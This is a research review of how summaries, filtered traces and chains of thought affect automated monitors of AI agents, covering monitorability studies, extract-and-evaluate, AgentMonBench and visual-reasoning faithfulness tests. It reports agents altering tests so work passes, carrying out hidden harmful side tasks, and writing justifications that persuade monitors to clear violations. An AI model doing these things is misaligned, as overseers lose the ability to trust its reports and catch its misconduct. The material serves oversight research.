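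Model summaries of long documents can draw more on the beginning and end than on the middle. *ARC* (2025) found this U-shaped pattern in every model it tested. The pattern was strongest for a set of Canadian legal cases, although the human summaries of those cases did not favour any fixed position. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) also found that models neglected evidence from the middle of documents, while the reference summaries in all but one of the datasets drew evenly on the whole text. Training on documents with their sections shuffled could reduce the bias, but it made the models' citations and evidence worse.

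The bias takes different forms. Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to the ending and too little to the beginning in at least 20% of its book summaries. *ThreadSumm* (2026), a system for summarising online discussions, showed no obvious bias in one example, where its summary left out 6 of 62 source sentences scattered through the text. This was a very small test on a short source. The U-shaped results for summaries are from the first half of 2025, and newer models may well be less affected.

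If the pattern persists, it is a particular problem for agents' traces. A run usually opens with the user's instructions and closes with the agent's report on its own work, so the work itself is in the middle. In the postage example, the agent altered the test at step 23 of 40. A summariser that favours the ending would also give extra weight to the agent's own account of its success. Splitting the trace into chunks may spread the coverage more evenly, but a summariser that combines the chunk summaries could still neglect those in the middle.

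### Conclusions that become too broad

A summary can also get the facts roughly right but apply them too widely. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category instead of a specific or quantified group, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. They compared how often such conclusions appeared in the summaries and in the originals.

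The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts. On the medical abstracts, broad conclusions were 45 to 60 percentage points more common in ChatGPT-4o's summaries than in the originals, depending on the prompt, and 56 to 73 points more common in Llama 3.3's. For the Claude models, the difference ranged from −1 to 20 points. For full articles, the models' summaries were also compared with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal's digest. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they contained broad conclusions, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

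Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies multiplied the overall odds of an error by about 1.9, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%.

Some of these changes are harmless. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" counted as a generalisation, but few readers would make a worse decision because of it. Others are more serious. One trial reported that two doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were already receiving certain other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". A similar error would occur in a trace summary if an agent searched 3 of 40 files for passwords and found none, but the summary read "the files contain no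 passwords".

A summariser can also be overconfident because it relies on an overconfident summary in its source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The test used one model and a few journals. An agent's final report is similar to an abstract, so a summariser that relies on it could easily miss doubts from earlier in the run.

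Current models still overstate what their sources establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question. The task is close to summarisation, because the answers had to describe what earlier papers established. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers, so they were probably new. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but it made this clear in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Some of that hedging may be fair, since a new question can have close predecessors. The claims about individual papers are harder to defend. In 43 cases, models described a cited paper as answering or nearly answering the question, and separate grading found 34 of these descriptions wrong.

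The models rejected 31 of those 34 claims when they checked the papers separately. A fixed template that combined the separate judgements and checks raised Astra's rate of clear answers from 8% to 95%. A second check is therefore worthwhile even if the same model does it. Waiting for more capable models may not be enough. Across 22 models, the more generally capable ones judged the questions more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their ordinary answers.

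### Ratings of shortened reasoning traces

One small set of human ratings concerns reasoning traces. It comes from *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models to score other models' answers and explain the scores. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote example explanations for the training, but about 20% were too wordy or repetitive, so GPT-4.1 mini shortened any example longer than 4,096 tokens. It was instructed to remove redundant or unnecessary loops of thought and keep the tone, style and progression. The shortened traces served as training data and were not used to supervise DeepSeek-R1.

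Five of the paper's authors rated 84 shortened traces for faithfulness to the originals (fidelity, in the terms used here) on this scale:

- 1: the summary omits key reasoning or introduces incorrect logic.
- 2: it has minor omissions or slightly different emphasis, but keeps the general logic and outcome.
- 3: it accurately includes all the core and necessary steps.

The average was 2.8 out of 3, with a spread of 0.5. Similarity of style averaged 2.7 out of 3, with a spread of 0.4. Anugraha and colleagues took the ratings as confirming that their data were of high quality, which is reasonable for training. But the paper also gives each rater's average and spread. If the spreads are standard deviations, five to seven of the 84 summaries would have received a 1. That would mean about 6% to 8% left out key reasoning or got the logic wrong, even though the task was only to remove repetition.

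These ratings are a poor guide to what an overseer would experience. The scale describes a 2 as acceptable for training, but a slight change of emphasis can mislead an overseer by turning "altered the test" into "fixed the test". The sample also came from data filtered to keep only traces whose final score matched the known correct one, so the raters saw none of the traces with wrong verdicts, which an overseer would most want to understand. Repeated reasoning that looks redundant may also be where a model reconsiders something it shouldn't do.

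Even if average scores were higher, summaries could still omit every rare detail that would change an overseer's decision, as the earlier pooled-score example showed. These studies don't report separately on such details. To measure how often summaries lose them, researchers need traces with known problems, so that they can compare how often a monitor catches each problem from the full trace and from the summary.

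## Experiments with automated monitors given full, filtered or condensed traces

Researchers can run the same monitor on several versions of a trace and count what it catches in each. In the results so far, some monitors catch much more when they can read an agent's reasoning, while others catch much less.

### What the chain of thought adds

In December 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, gave the full account of OpenAI's 13 evaluations. Their usual monitor was GPT-5 Thinking at its high reasoning setting. It judged runs from one of three inputs:

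- the chain of thought alone
- the actions alone, meaning tool calls, tool results and the final answer
- everything together

The evaluations use three kinds of question. The first is whether a detail added to the prompt, such as a patient's own diagnosis, influenced the model's answer. The second is whether the model's text shows it using one of the few known solutions to a maths or physics problem. The third is about the agent's conduct, for instance whether it cheated on a coding task that nobody could complete honestly.

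Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = share of positive cases it flags × share of negative cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating runs and clears 95% of the honest ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every run scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one agent cheats more often than another.

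Nobody knows whether a hint influenced the model's answer in any single run. Suppose a model picks option C 25% of the time without a hint and 85% with one. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted runs in which the model chose C. Guan and colleagues give a monitor a full score on the positive cases if it flags at least that share of those runs.

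On average, monitors that read only the agent's chain of thought did better than monitors that read only its actions, and monitors that read the full trace did better still. Monitors can also improve by reasoning for longer, and OpenAI found that they improved faster when they could read the agent's chain of thought.

Some of this advantage probably arises because some of the questions concern reasons rather than conduct. A list of actions will rarely show whether a patient's opinion swayed a diagnosis, but an overseer can check the log to see whether an agent altered a test. On the questions about conduct, monitors that read the chain of thought still caught most of the misbehaviour, except in tasks with missing information or broken tools. They also raised a fair number of false alarms, and Guan and colleagues had not adjusted them to a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

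In another experiment, the researchers asked the agent a follow-up question after a run, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and let the monitor read the new chain of thought as well. This improved the monitor's scores, and repeating the question improved them further. The gain was smaller when the monitor saw only the agent's reply to the question. The reply contained less useful evidence than the reasoning behind it, which is a reason to be wary of summaries that agents write about their own work.

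These results are for models from 2025, before the decline in monitorability that came with GPT-6 Astra. That decline also affects monitors that read the full context. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

### When a filtered trace works better

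Researchers who compared four kinds of monitor in early 2026 found that reading everything was rarely the best choice. The agents had an ordinary task and, in some runs, also had instructions to carry out a harmful side task. One monitor read only the agent's actions, another read only its chain of thought, and a third read both. The fourth used extract-and-evaluate, in which one model picked out suspicious passages and a second judged them alongside a description of the main task.

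The researchers tested eight combinations of monitor and environment. In seven of them, some form of filtering beat giving the monitor both the reasoning and the actions. The exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SHADE-Arena, a set of long tasks for a personal assistant. The actions-only monitor, which saw none of the reasoning, came last in five of the eight combinations and never came first.

Extract-and-evaluate helped most in BigCodeBench-Sabotage, a set of single-step programming problems. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of harmless runs. With the small model GPT-4.1 mini as both extractor and judge, the method raised the detection rate by 16.8 percentage points over the best alternative, and by 19.9 points on the subtle side tasks. With the larger GPT-4.1 as judge, the gains rose to 31.5 and 39 points, though part of that increase comes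 from the better judge. This setup is fairly cheap because the small model processes most of the text.

The data processing inequality rules out such gains for an ideal reader, so they must come from the limits of the judging model. The extractor is also limited. In SHADE-Arena, it quite often left out the most suspicious passages because it judged the side task harmless or found an innocent explanation for it, so the second model had no evidence to flag. A summariser that made the same errors would leave signs of misbehaviour out of its summary.

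The transcripts suggest why unfiltered reasoning can hurt monitoring. Arnav and colleagues hypothesized in 2025 that monitors accept the justifications an agent gives for its actions, and the later experiments support this. Agents often wrote openly about the side task, and monitors concluded that the user must have asked for it, even though they could see the user's actual instructions. A judge that saw only a few extracts was more likely to notice that the side task didn't match those instructions.

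Small monitors seem more vulnerable. In all three environments, GPT-4.1 mini gained more from extraction than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Small models may be easier to persuade, or they may just be worse at finding things in a long text. Larger monitors can be fooled as well. Guan and colleagues mention a few cases in OpenAI's training runs where text in an agent's final response misled their monitors.

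The traces in the filtering experiments ranged from 1,000 to 40,000 tokens. The researchers expect filtering to remain useful for much longer traces, partly because developers will choose cheaper monitors to save money. Their expectation is plausible but untested, and they do not yet recommend extract-and-evaluate for practical use.

### From 19% missed to 51%

Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, reports a UK AISI test in which a much stronger monitor missed more violations when it was also given the chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation that involved no real systems. It failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation when it had only the action log, and 51% when it also had the full chain of thought.

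Exame traces the comparison to OpenAI's system card, which, according to the magazine, gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the decline. If the monitor judged the same records once under each condition, there were at least 37, the smallest number for which whole numbers of misses (7 and 19) round to the reported 19% and 51%. Even with only 37 independent records, a rough 95% confidence interval for the increase in misses would run from 12 to 53 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the records were repeated attempts at just a few scenarios.

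The missing false-alarm rate is a bigger problem. A monitor that reads sympathetic reasoning may become more lenient towards good and bad runs alike. Suppose the chain of thought had also reduced false alarms from 40% to zero. On Guan and colleagues' measure, the monitor would have scored 0.49 both without the reasoning (0.81 × 0.60) and with it (0.49 × 1). It would have missed far more violations without becoming any worse at telling good runs from bad. An overseer would still want to know about the extra misses, but lowering the threshold for raising an alarm might be enough to fix them.

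In a commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card, thezvi relays that monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they saw both reasoning and actions. This is compatible with the monitor missing 51% of violations in one simulation, but it suggests that this figure is not the monitor's general miss rate.

### The tasks in AgentMonBench

A monitor that only raises an alarm leaves the overseer to work out what happened. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether monitors can name a specific decision that a user should check and point to the evidence for it. It has three sets of 100 software tasks.

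**SpecGAP** pairs each program with a document that describes what it should do, then deletes four or five requirements from each document, 484 in total. The monitor has to identify the important choices in the program that the document no longer covers. One example is how to score unanswered questions in a test of AI models, a choice that can reverse the models' ranking.

**SilentSwap** changes the program but not the document. Each program contains five alterations that contradict the document but pass all the existing tests. For instance, a program that should count only exact matches might count answers with a similar meaning. To confirm that each alteration was real, the researchers wrote a test that had to fail whenever that alteration was present and pass whenever it was absent, with or without the other four.

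**FeedbackTrace** is the closest of the three to ordinary oversight. It uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, each ending just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to use the earlier part of the session, which averages about 54,000 tokens, to identify the decision the user was about to object to. In one example, an agent's clean-up step risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

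The reference answers in FeedbackTrace all state what the agent decided, what follows from it, and what the user should confirm. This fixed form would also suit a summary for an overseer. For the postage run, such an answer might read: "The agent changed the expected price in one test from 12.50 to 11.90. This makes the test pass without showing that the price is right. The user should confirm whether 11.90 is correct." Each factual claim needs support from one or two passages in the trace, and the user's later objection doesn't count as evidence.

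Two people independently reviewed the reference answers for all three sets and agreed on 92% to 94% of them.

### How the behaviour graph works

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to rearrange a trace for the monitor, which they call the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. The graph has four parts:

G = (E, B, S, R)

E is the evidence, B the behaviours, S the scopes and R the relations between scopes. For an agent's run, the method works as follows:

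1. A program cuts the run into pieces of evidence, the source-linked units described earlier.
2. The program groups pieces from the same activity into a behaviour with three slots: what the user demanded, what the agent did, and how it responded.
3. It collects related behaviours into a scope, which roughly corresponds to one task within the session.
4. It links scopes where the evidence shows an explicit connection between them.
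5. It presents the behaviours to the monitor scope by scope, in their original order. It labels the scope of the latest behaviour "current" and the others "history".

In the postage run, this could bring together the request to get all 31 tests passing, the edit at step 23 and the agent's report of success, even if thousands of tokens had separated them. The monitor would still have to recognise that the edit matters.

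For a program and its document, the three slots are a condition, an operation and a result. The monitor first chooses files from a ranked list. The software then finds the parts of those files that match the document and adds everything directly linked to them. It shows these parts alongside the relevant passages and the source code. This version does leave out parts that neither match the document nor link directly to a part that does.

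### What the monitors found

Eight models served as monitors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Sun and colleagues compared giving monitors the graph with giving them direct access to the material. In FeedbackTrace, direct access meant the complete session in chronological order. In the other two sets, it meant that monitors could search the files and read blocks of up to 400 lines. Those two sets also had a second baseline, an adapted version of RepoGraph, an existing tool that retrieves a function or class and the code directly linked to it.

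The table gives simple averages over the eight monitors. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task and what the score measures | Direct access | RepoGraph | Behaviour graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP: identifying the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| SpecGAP: locating the code behind them | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SilentSwap: locating the altered lines | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| SilentSwap: explaining the alterations | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
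| FeedbackTrace: identifying the decision | 0.42 | not applicable | 0.47 |
| FeedbackTrace: citing a correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | not applicable | 0.56 |

The graph helped monitors find evidence more than it helped them understand it. On SilentSwap, GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the altered lines rose from 0.46 to 0.67, but its score for explaining the alterations stayed at 0.60. On FeedbackTrace, all eight monitors cited correct evidence more often with the graph, but GPT-5.6 Terra became very slightly worse at identifying the decision. Linking a summary to its sources would probably have the same limitation, because a reader taken to the right line may still not see what is wrong with it.

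A monitor gets full marks for explaining a program's alterations only if it explains all five, half marks for four, and none for three or fewer. On FeedbackTrace, it gets half marks for a partly correct decision. The scores are therefore not simple percentages. Two other models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, judged the explanations and decisions, while fixed rules scored the locations and citations, so the gains in finding evidence are the more reliable result.

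Even with the graph, the highest score for identifying the decision was only 0.52. But six of the eight monitors ran with their reasoning switched off, and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran at a low reasoning setting. Those two had the highest scores for explaining the alterations in SilentSwap. The low scores may therefore reflect the monitors' limited reasoning as much as the limits of current models.

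Monitors scored lower on longer inputs. Sun and colleagues divided the FeedbackTrace sessions into three groups by length and averaged the results for three of the monitors. With direct access, the share of sessions in which a monitor cited correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest group to 42% in the longest, where the median length was about 86,000 tokens. Using the graph raised the share for the longest group to 53%. Long sessions may also be harder because they probably involve more complicated work.

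Every FeedbackTrace session contains a decision worth checking, so these scores can't measure how often a monitor would question a user needlessly. That rate matters because a user who gets ten needless questions a day will soon stop reading them.

Sun and colleagues also built the graph into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested it on five research tasks. In one, checks of an outside service had passed using stored responses, so nobody knew whether the live connection worked. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the new system and in none when it worked alone. The system also told Codex when to review its work and what to look for, so the improvement can't be attributed to the graph alone.

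### Length, persuasion and shared blind spots

Monitors that do worse with more text might do so because the length of the trace distracts them, the agent's reasoning persuades them, or they miss the same things the agent misses.

The AgentMonBench results favour length, and so does a comparison from the filtering experiments. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 61.7% of subtle side tasks when Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode, and 20.0% when it ran with it. The transcripts without the reasoning mode were about ten times shorter. But length can't be the whole story. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, at least for a strong monitor. And extraction helped most on single-step programming problems, not on the long assistant tasks, where a distracted monitor should have needed it most. (The extractor's own mistakes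 on those tasks make this second point weaker than it looks.)

Persuasion fits the transcripts better, because the monitors had the user's instructions and still believed the agent's account. It would also explain why the damage varies so much between studies, since reasoning helps when it contains an admission and hurts when it contains an excuse that the monitor accepts. The British result looks like the second case. In that test the monitor caught 81% of the violations from the action log alone, so the reasoning could reveal few further violations but could excuse many that the monitor would otherwise have caught. This is still a guess, since nobody has published the transcripts.

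UK AISI raises the possibility of correlated failures, in which models from the same family make mistakes in the same cases. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which limited its choice of monitor. Correlated failures matter most when an overseer relies on a second monitor as a safeguard. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations, together they miss only 4% when their failures are independent, but 20% when they always fail on the same cases.

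However, a general blind spot can't explain the rise from 19% to 51%. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra belonged to the same family in both conditions, and the monitor caught most of the violations when it saw only the actions. The blind spot would have to concern the reasoning. For example, a monitor might be more easily persuaded by a model from its own family because it would have made the same argument. Guan and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that OpenAI's monitors may be better at reading OpenAI's agents because they share habits of expression. They could not test this because all their monitors came from OpenAI.

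### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test all three explanations with one set of runs, some with violations and some without. Each monitor would judge every run from the actions alone, from the actions plus the full chain of thought, and from the actions plus harmless text of the same length. Some monitors would come from the agent's family and some from other developers. The table shows how misses would change under each explanation, compared with when monitors see only the actions.

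| Added to the actions | Distraction by length | Persuasion by the trace | Blind spot shared within a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | More misses | More misses | More misses, but only by monitors from the agent's family |
| Harmless text of the same length | More misses | No change | No change |

The researchers would have to set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate in every condition to remove the doubt about leniency. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% to 35%, they would also need about 140 runs with violations in each condition, or fewer if they used the same runs throughout. A further version could delete the agent's justifications but keep the rest of its reasoning. If misses then fell back, an overseer would have good reason to ask a summariser to report the agent's actions separately from its stated reasons for them.

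### Full traces against rewritten ones

None of these experiments compares a full trace with a rewritten summary of it. Extract-and-evaluate copies passages unchanged, and the behaviour graph rearranges the original text. Guan and colleagues tested only models whose full reasoning they could read, which excluded the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and the Claude 4 series because their developers provide only summaries. The closest comparison is in the earlier work on computer-use agents, where a judge used screenshots, detailed narratives or short summaries to pick the most successful attempt, not to detect misconduct.

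The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A monitor would judge the same runs from the full trace, from extracted passages, and from a rewritten summary of the same length as the extracts. Any difference between its judgments from the extracts and from the summary would show the effect of rewriting, provided both covered the same events.

They should also report which violations the monitor caught from each version. Here is an invented result for 100 runs with violations:

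| | Caught from the summary | Missed from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught from the full trace** | 55 | 20 |
| **Missed from the full trace** | 20 | 5 |

The monitor catches 75 violations from the full trace and 75 from the summary. The summary hides 20 that the monitor catches in the full trace, and the monitor overlooks 20 in the full trace that it catches in the summary. Running the monitor on both would catch 95. If the 20 hidden by the summary were mostly one-line edits like step 23, the summary would have a serious weakness that the equal totals don't show.

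## Tests of machine descriptions of video and visual reasoning

A faulty description of a screenshot or video will mislead the overseer even if the summariser keeps every word of it. Another difficulty is that the images a model uses while reasoning may have had little effect on its answer.

### Matching a description to events in a video

Evaluators need an ordered list of the events in a video to score a description of it. In an invented example, a model describes a recording of a robot clearing a table: "The robot lifts a cup. A person comes close and the robot stops. It wipes the table, then sets the cup on a tray." People who watched the recording listed six events.

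| Time | Event in the recording | Matching claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0:03 | The robot lifts a cup | "lifts a cup" |
| 0:09 | The cup slips in the gripper | None |
| 0:10 | The robot stops | "the robot stops" |
| 0:14 | A person steps within reach of the arm | "A person comes close" |
| 0:16 | The robot starts moving again | None |
| 0:31 | The robot sets the cup on a tray | "sets the cup on a tray" |

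The description makes five claims. Four match an event and one, the wiping, is invented, so accuracy is 4/5. Four of the six events appear, so completeness is 4/6. Order must be scored separately. The four matched claims form six pairs, one of which is reversed, so the order score is 5/6.

These scores look respectable, but the description wrongly suggests that the robot stopped for the person. In the recording, it stopped just after the cup slipped, then started moving again with the person within reach. The reversed pair and the missing restart together create this impression, and none of the three scores measures how serious the error is.

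The scores also depend on the matching rules. A strict evaluator might not accept "comes close" as a match for "steps within reach of the arm". Another method allows matches only in the order of the events, which leaves either the person's approach or the robot's stop unmatched and lowers the scores to 3/5 and 3/6.

Omitting a brief event from the description of a long recording barely changes an average score, as with rare details in text. If people list 600 events in a two-hour video, leaving out one of them, such as a restart, lowers completeness by less than 0.2 percentage points.

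Some judges read screenshots from a computer-use run and pass or fail the whole run. Rosset and colleagues measured how often their system wrongly passed runs, which is useful to someone who wants verdicts. But that rate doesn't show whether the judge never looked at the decisive screenshot, misread it, or read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. Choosing screenshots better would fix only the first of these errors.

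### Changes between two images

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the shortest visual sequence, a pair of images. It contains 3,000 pairs of realistic images that differ in known ways. GPT-4o planned the edits, an image-editing program carried them out, and people checked the results. Each edit changed an object's colour, removed an object or moved one. Some pairs have one difference and others have two to five.

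Because the researchers made the changes themselves, they could count omissions as well as false reports. The table gives scores on pairs with several differences for four of the 12 models they tested. Accuracy is the share of reported changes of the right type, and completeness is the share of real changes that the model reported.

| Model | Accuracy, all changes | Completeness, all changes | Accuracy, removals | Completeness, removals |
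|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5% | 55.9% | 95.4% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 52.3% | 94.3% | 38.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.6% | 48.8% | 94.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86.5% | 42.3% | 98.1% | 23.8% |

When Claude 4.5 Haiku reported a removed object, it was almost always right, but it reported fewer than one removal in four. An overseer who checked only its claims would think it very reliable. GLM-4.5V detected a change in 92.5% of pairs but reported little more than half of the changes.

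Removals also matter in computer-use runs, where a file may disappear from a folder or a warning from a page. The behaviour narratives described earlier also depend on a model describing what changed between two screenshots, although the model is given the action that came between them and can use an enlarged crop. Text in the screenshots may also make changes easier to name. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but the gap between accuracy and completeness is worth testing for in newer models.

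Lv and colleagues also asked models whether two images were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the rate rose from 16.5% to 37.5%. The researchers suggest that models fall back on guesses or habits of language when they can't make out a small difference.

Some open-weight models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. MiniCPM-V 2.6, for example, did so on 10.9% of hard pairs and 23.0% of easy pairs. This may be because a model that fails to detect the small change can consistently answer "same". Asking both questions is an easy way to catch guesses, but two consistent answers are weak evidence that a model detected every difference.

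### The right region with the wrong description

When a model writes a word, its attention weights determine how strongly it draws on each part of the input, including parts of an image. Lv and colleagues compared these weights with the model's text and described two kinds of failure. In the first, the model gives almost no weight to the region that changed and appears to guess. In the second, the model concentrates its weights on the right region but describes it wrongly, for instance by naming the wrong colour.

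They interpret the second failure as the model making up a plausible account that overrides what it has seen. That is possible, but attention on a region doesn't prove that the model extracted the right colour from it. They illustrate this failure with individual cases and give no rate, so the evidence doesn't show how common it is.

A broader score measures how well a model's reasoning matches the visual evidence. GLM-4.5V scored highest, with 58.3 out of 100, and the other 11 models scored between 23.4 and 44.8. Lv and colleagues interpret GLM-4.5V's score to mean that nearly 42% of reasoning steps were not fully grounded in the images.

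They also found that the weight on the images declined as the reasoning went on. Their remedy increases that weight while the model writes and favours words that depend on the relevant region. It raised the score of the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 29.5 to 33.7.

A summariser could use attention weights to mark the part of a screenshot that each statement is based on, much as a source link points to a line in a log. These marks would help an overseer find the place to check, but the overseer would still need to check it.

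### False observations within a chain of thought

A model that reasons about a picture mixes observations with inferences. "The sign is red" is an observation, and "so the car has to stop" is an inference. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, test the observations separately:

1. A judge model first writes a detailed description of the image.
2. It divides the chain of thought into steps and labels each one as perception or reasoning.
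3. It marks each perception step as supported or unsupported by the image.
4. The researchers divide the number of unsupported perception steps by the number of all perception steps.

The result is called the unfaithful perception rate, so lower is better. "Unfaithful" here means that the text doesn't match the picture, not that it misrepresents the model's computation.

Most of the results come from ThinkLite-VL, a small 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The share of unsupported perception steps was 8.4%, 13.4% and 22.0% on three sets of questions. If errors were independent, a chain with three perception steps would contain at least one false observation 23% of the time at the lowest rate and 53% at the highest. Real errors probably cluster in difficult images, so fewer chains would be affected, but some would contain several errors.

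The researchers show reasoning chains that describe things the image doesn't contain and still end with the right option, as well as chains that describe the image accurately but reach a wrong answer through bad logic. An overseer who spot-checks only final answers would miss the false descriptions in the first group, and a summariser could report them as facts about the scene.

To test the judges, two of the researchers annotated 300 chains. The best judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a correlation with them of 0.93 for perception steps and 0.69 for unsupported ones. So it was very good at recognising observations but only fairly good at deciding whether they were true. Because the comparison used the number of such steps in each chain, a judge and a person who each marked one step as unsupported would agree even if they had marked different steps.

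The rate measures only accuracy. In the earlier flight booking, a model could write "this is the payment page" and never mention the ticked insurance box. It would get a perfect score because its one observation is true.

Uppaal and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet check the observations and ask ThinkLite-VL to rewrite unsupported ones, up to three times each. The rate fell from 22.0% to 7.9% on the question set HallusionBench and from 8.4% to 1.7% on another, MMVP. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own steps on MMVP, the rate fell only to 6.5%, which supports using a separate, stronger checker.

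The repairs worked less often than these rates might suggest. Of 5,532 steps sent back for rewriting, the model corrected 3,315 (60%) within three attempts, including 2,096 on the first. The final judge and the checker are both Claude models, so the judge may have missed some of the same errors.

Rewriting can make a trace more useful to a summariser, but it also removes evidence. An overseer investigating why an agent pressed the wrong button needs to know that the agent mistook "Delete" for "Save". The software should therefore store the original step alongside the corrected one.

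### Swapping the crops

A model may crop the right part of an image but not use the crop. Liu and colleagues tested this with DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models trained by reinforcement learning to zoom in while they reason. The questions came from V* Bench, which covers small objects in detailed images, and HR-Bench, which has even larger images.

In one condition, the researchers replaced each crop with a randomly shifted and resized one that barely overlapped the original, and left the written reasoning as it was. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the writing, such as a wrong colour. The model then answered again. They measured each effect as:

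effect = accuracy with the change − accuracy without it

| Model and test | Original accuracy | Effect of a mistake in the text | Effect of wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | 89.00% | −13.09 points | −1.05 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | 87.43% | −8.20 points | −1.64 points |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | −9.00 points | +0.12 points |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −3.16 points | −0.55 points |

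All four effects of the text mistakes were statistically significant, but none of the effects of the wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise also made little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored the visual evidence in their reasoning.

The results are good evidence for a narrower conclusion, that these models could do without the crops at the moment of answering. They don't show that the crops had no influence on the text written earlier. The models still had the full original picture, so they could find the cyclist's helmet without the crop, and their unchanged text might already say "the helmet is red". The two changes also differed in strength. GPT-4o's mistake pointed towards a particular wrong option, whereas a misplaced crop only removed support for the right one.

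The crops were often poor evidence. On V* Bench, DeepEyes answered 89% of questions correctly, but GPT-4o judged that its crops supported the answer in only 50.0% of cases. GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 59.4% of cases. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26.2% and 41.0%. When a question concerned the positions of several objects, DeepEyes' crops supported its answer only 10.5% of the time. People who labelled the V* Bench cases agreed with about 90% of GPT-4o's judgements, so its errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps.

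Liu and colleagues blame the way developers reward these models. A model can earn credit for including a crop even if the crop shows nothing useful. The researchers trained another model with an added reward, given only when a judge could answer the question from the crops alone. The reward was larger for smaller crops because, without this condition, the model learned to select the entire picture as a crop, usually twice.

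On V* Bench, the new model's crops supported its answer in 61.3% of cases and were enough to answer the question in 75.9%. Wrong crops now lowered its accuracy by 3.66 points, a small but statistically significant effect. More relevant crops didn't consistently raise accuracy across the models and tasks, so developers who train only for correct answers may have little incentive to make crops more relevant.

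### Whether a monitor can tell image from text

An overseer may want to know whether an agent acted on what it saw or on text it was given. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor can determine this from the chain of thought.

One test used maths problems that appear entirely inside an image, including the question and the answer choices. An added line of text suggested a wrong option. In different versions, the suggestion came from a Stanford professor, a user's guess, debugging output, or an exam solution obtained through bribery. Because the image contained the whole problem, a shift towards the suggested option showed that the added text had influenced the model.

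The researchers kept only problems that a model solved in more than half of its attempts without a hint. They sampled ten answers to each problem with the hint and ten without it, then compared how often the model chose the suggested option. The professor's opinion had more influence than the user's, and the debugging line had the least.

The researchers then had a monitor read the reasoning under one of two instructions. In the first, they told the monitor that there might have been a hint and asked whether the hint had influenced the model. In the second, they didn't mention hints and asked whether the model had relied mainly on text or on the image. They scored the monitor as Guan and colleagues did.

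Two models without special reasoning training rarely mentioned the hint, but their short explanations contained visible contradictions, so the second instruction worked better. In one example, a model calculated an angle of 55 degrees, wrote that this wasn't among the options, and chose the hinted 90 degrees. The monitor instructed to look for a hint cleared the response, while the monitor given the instruction about the image detected that the answer didn't follow.

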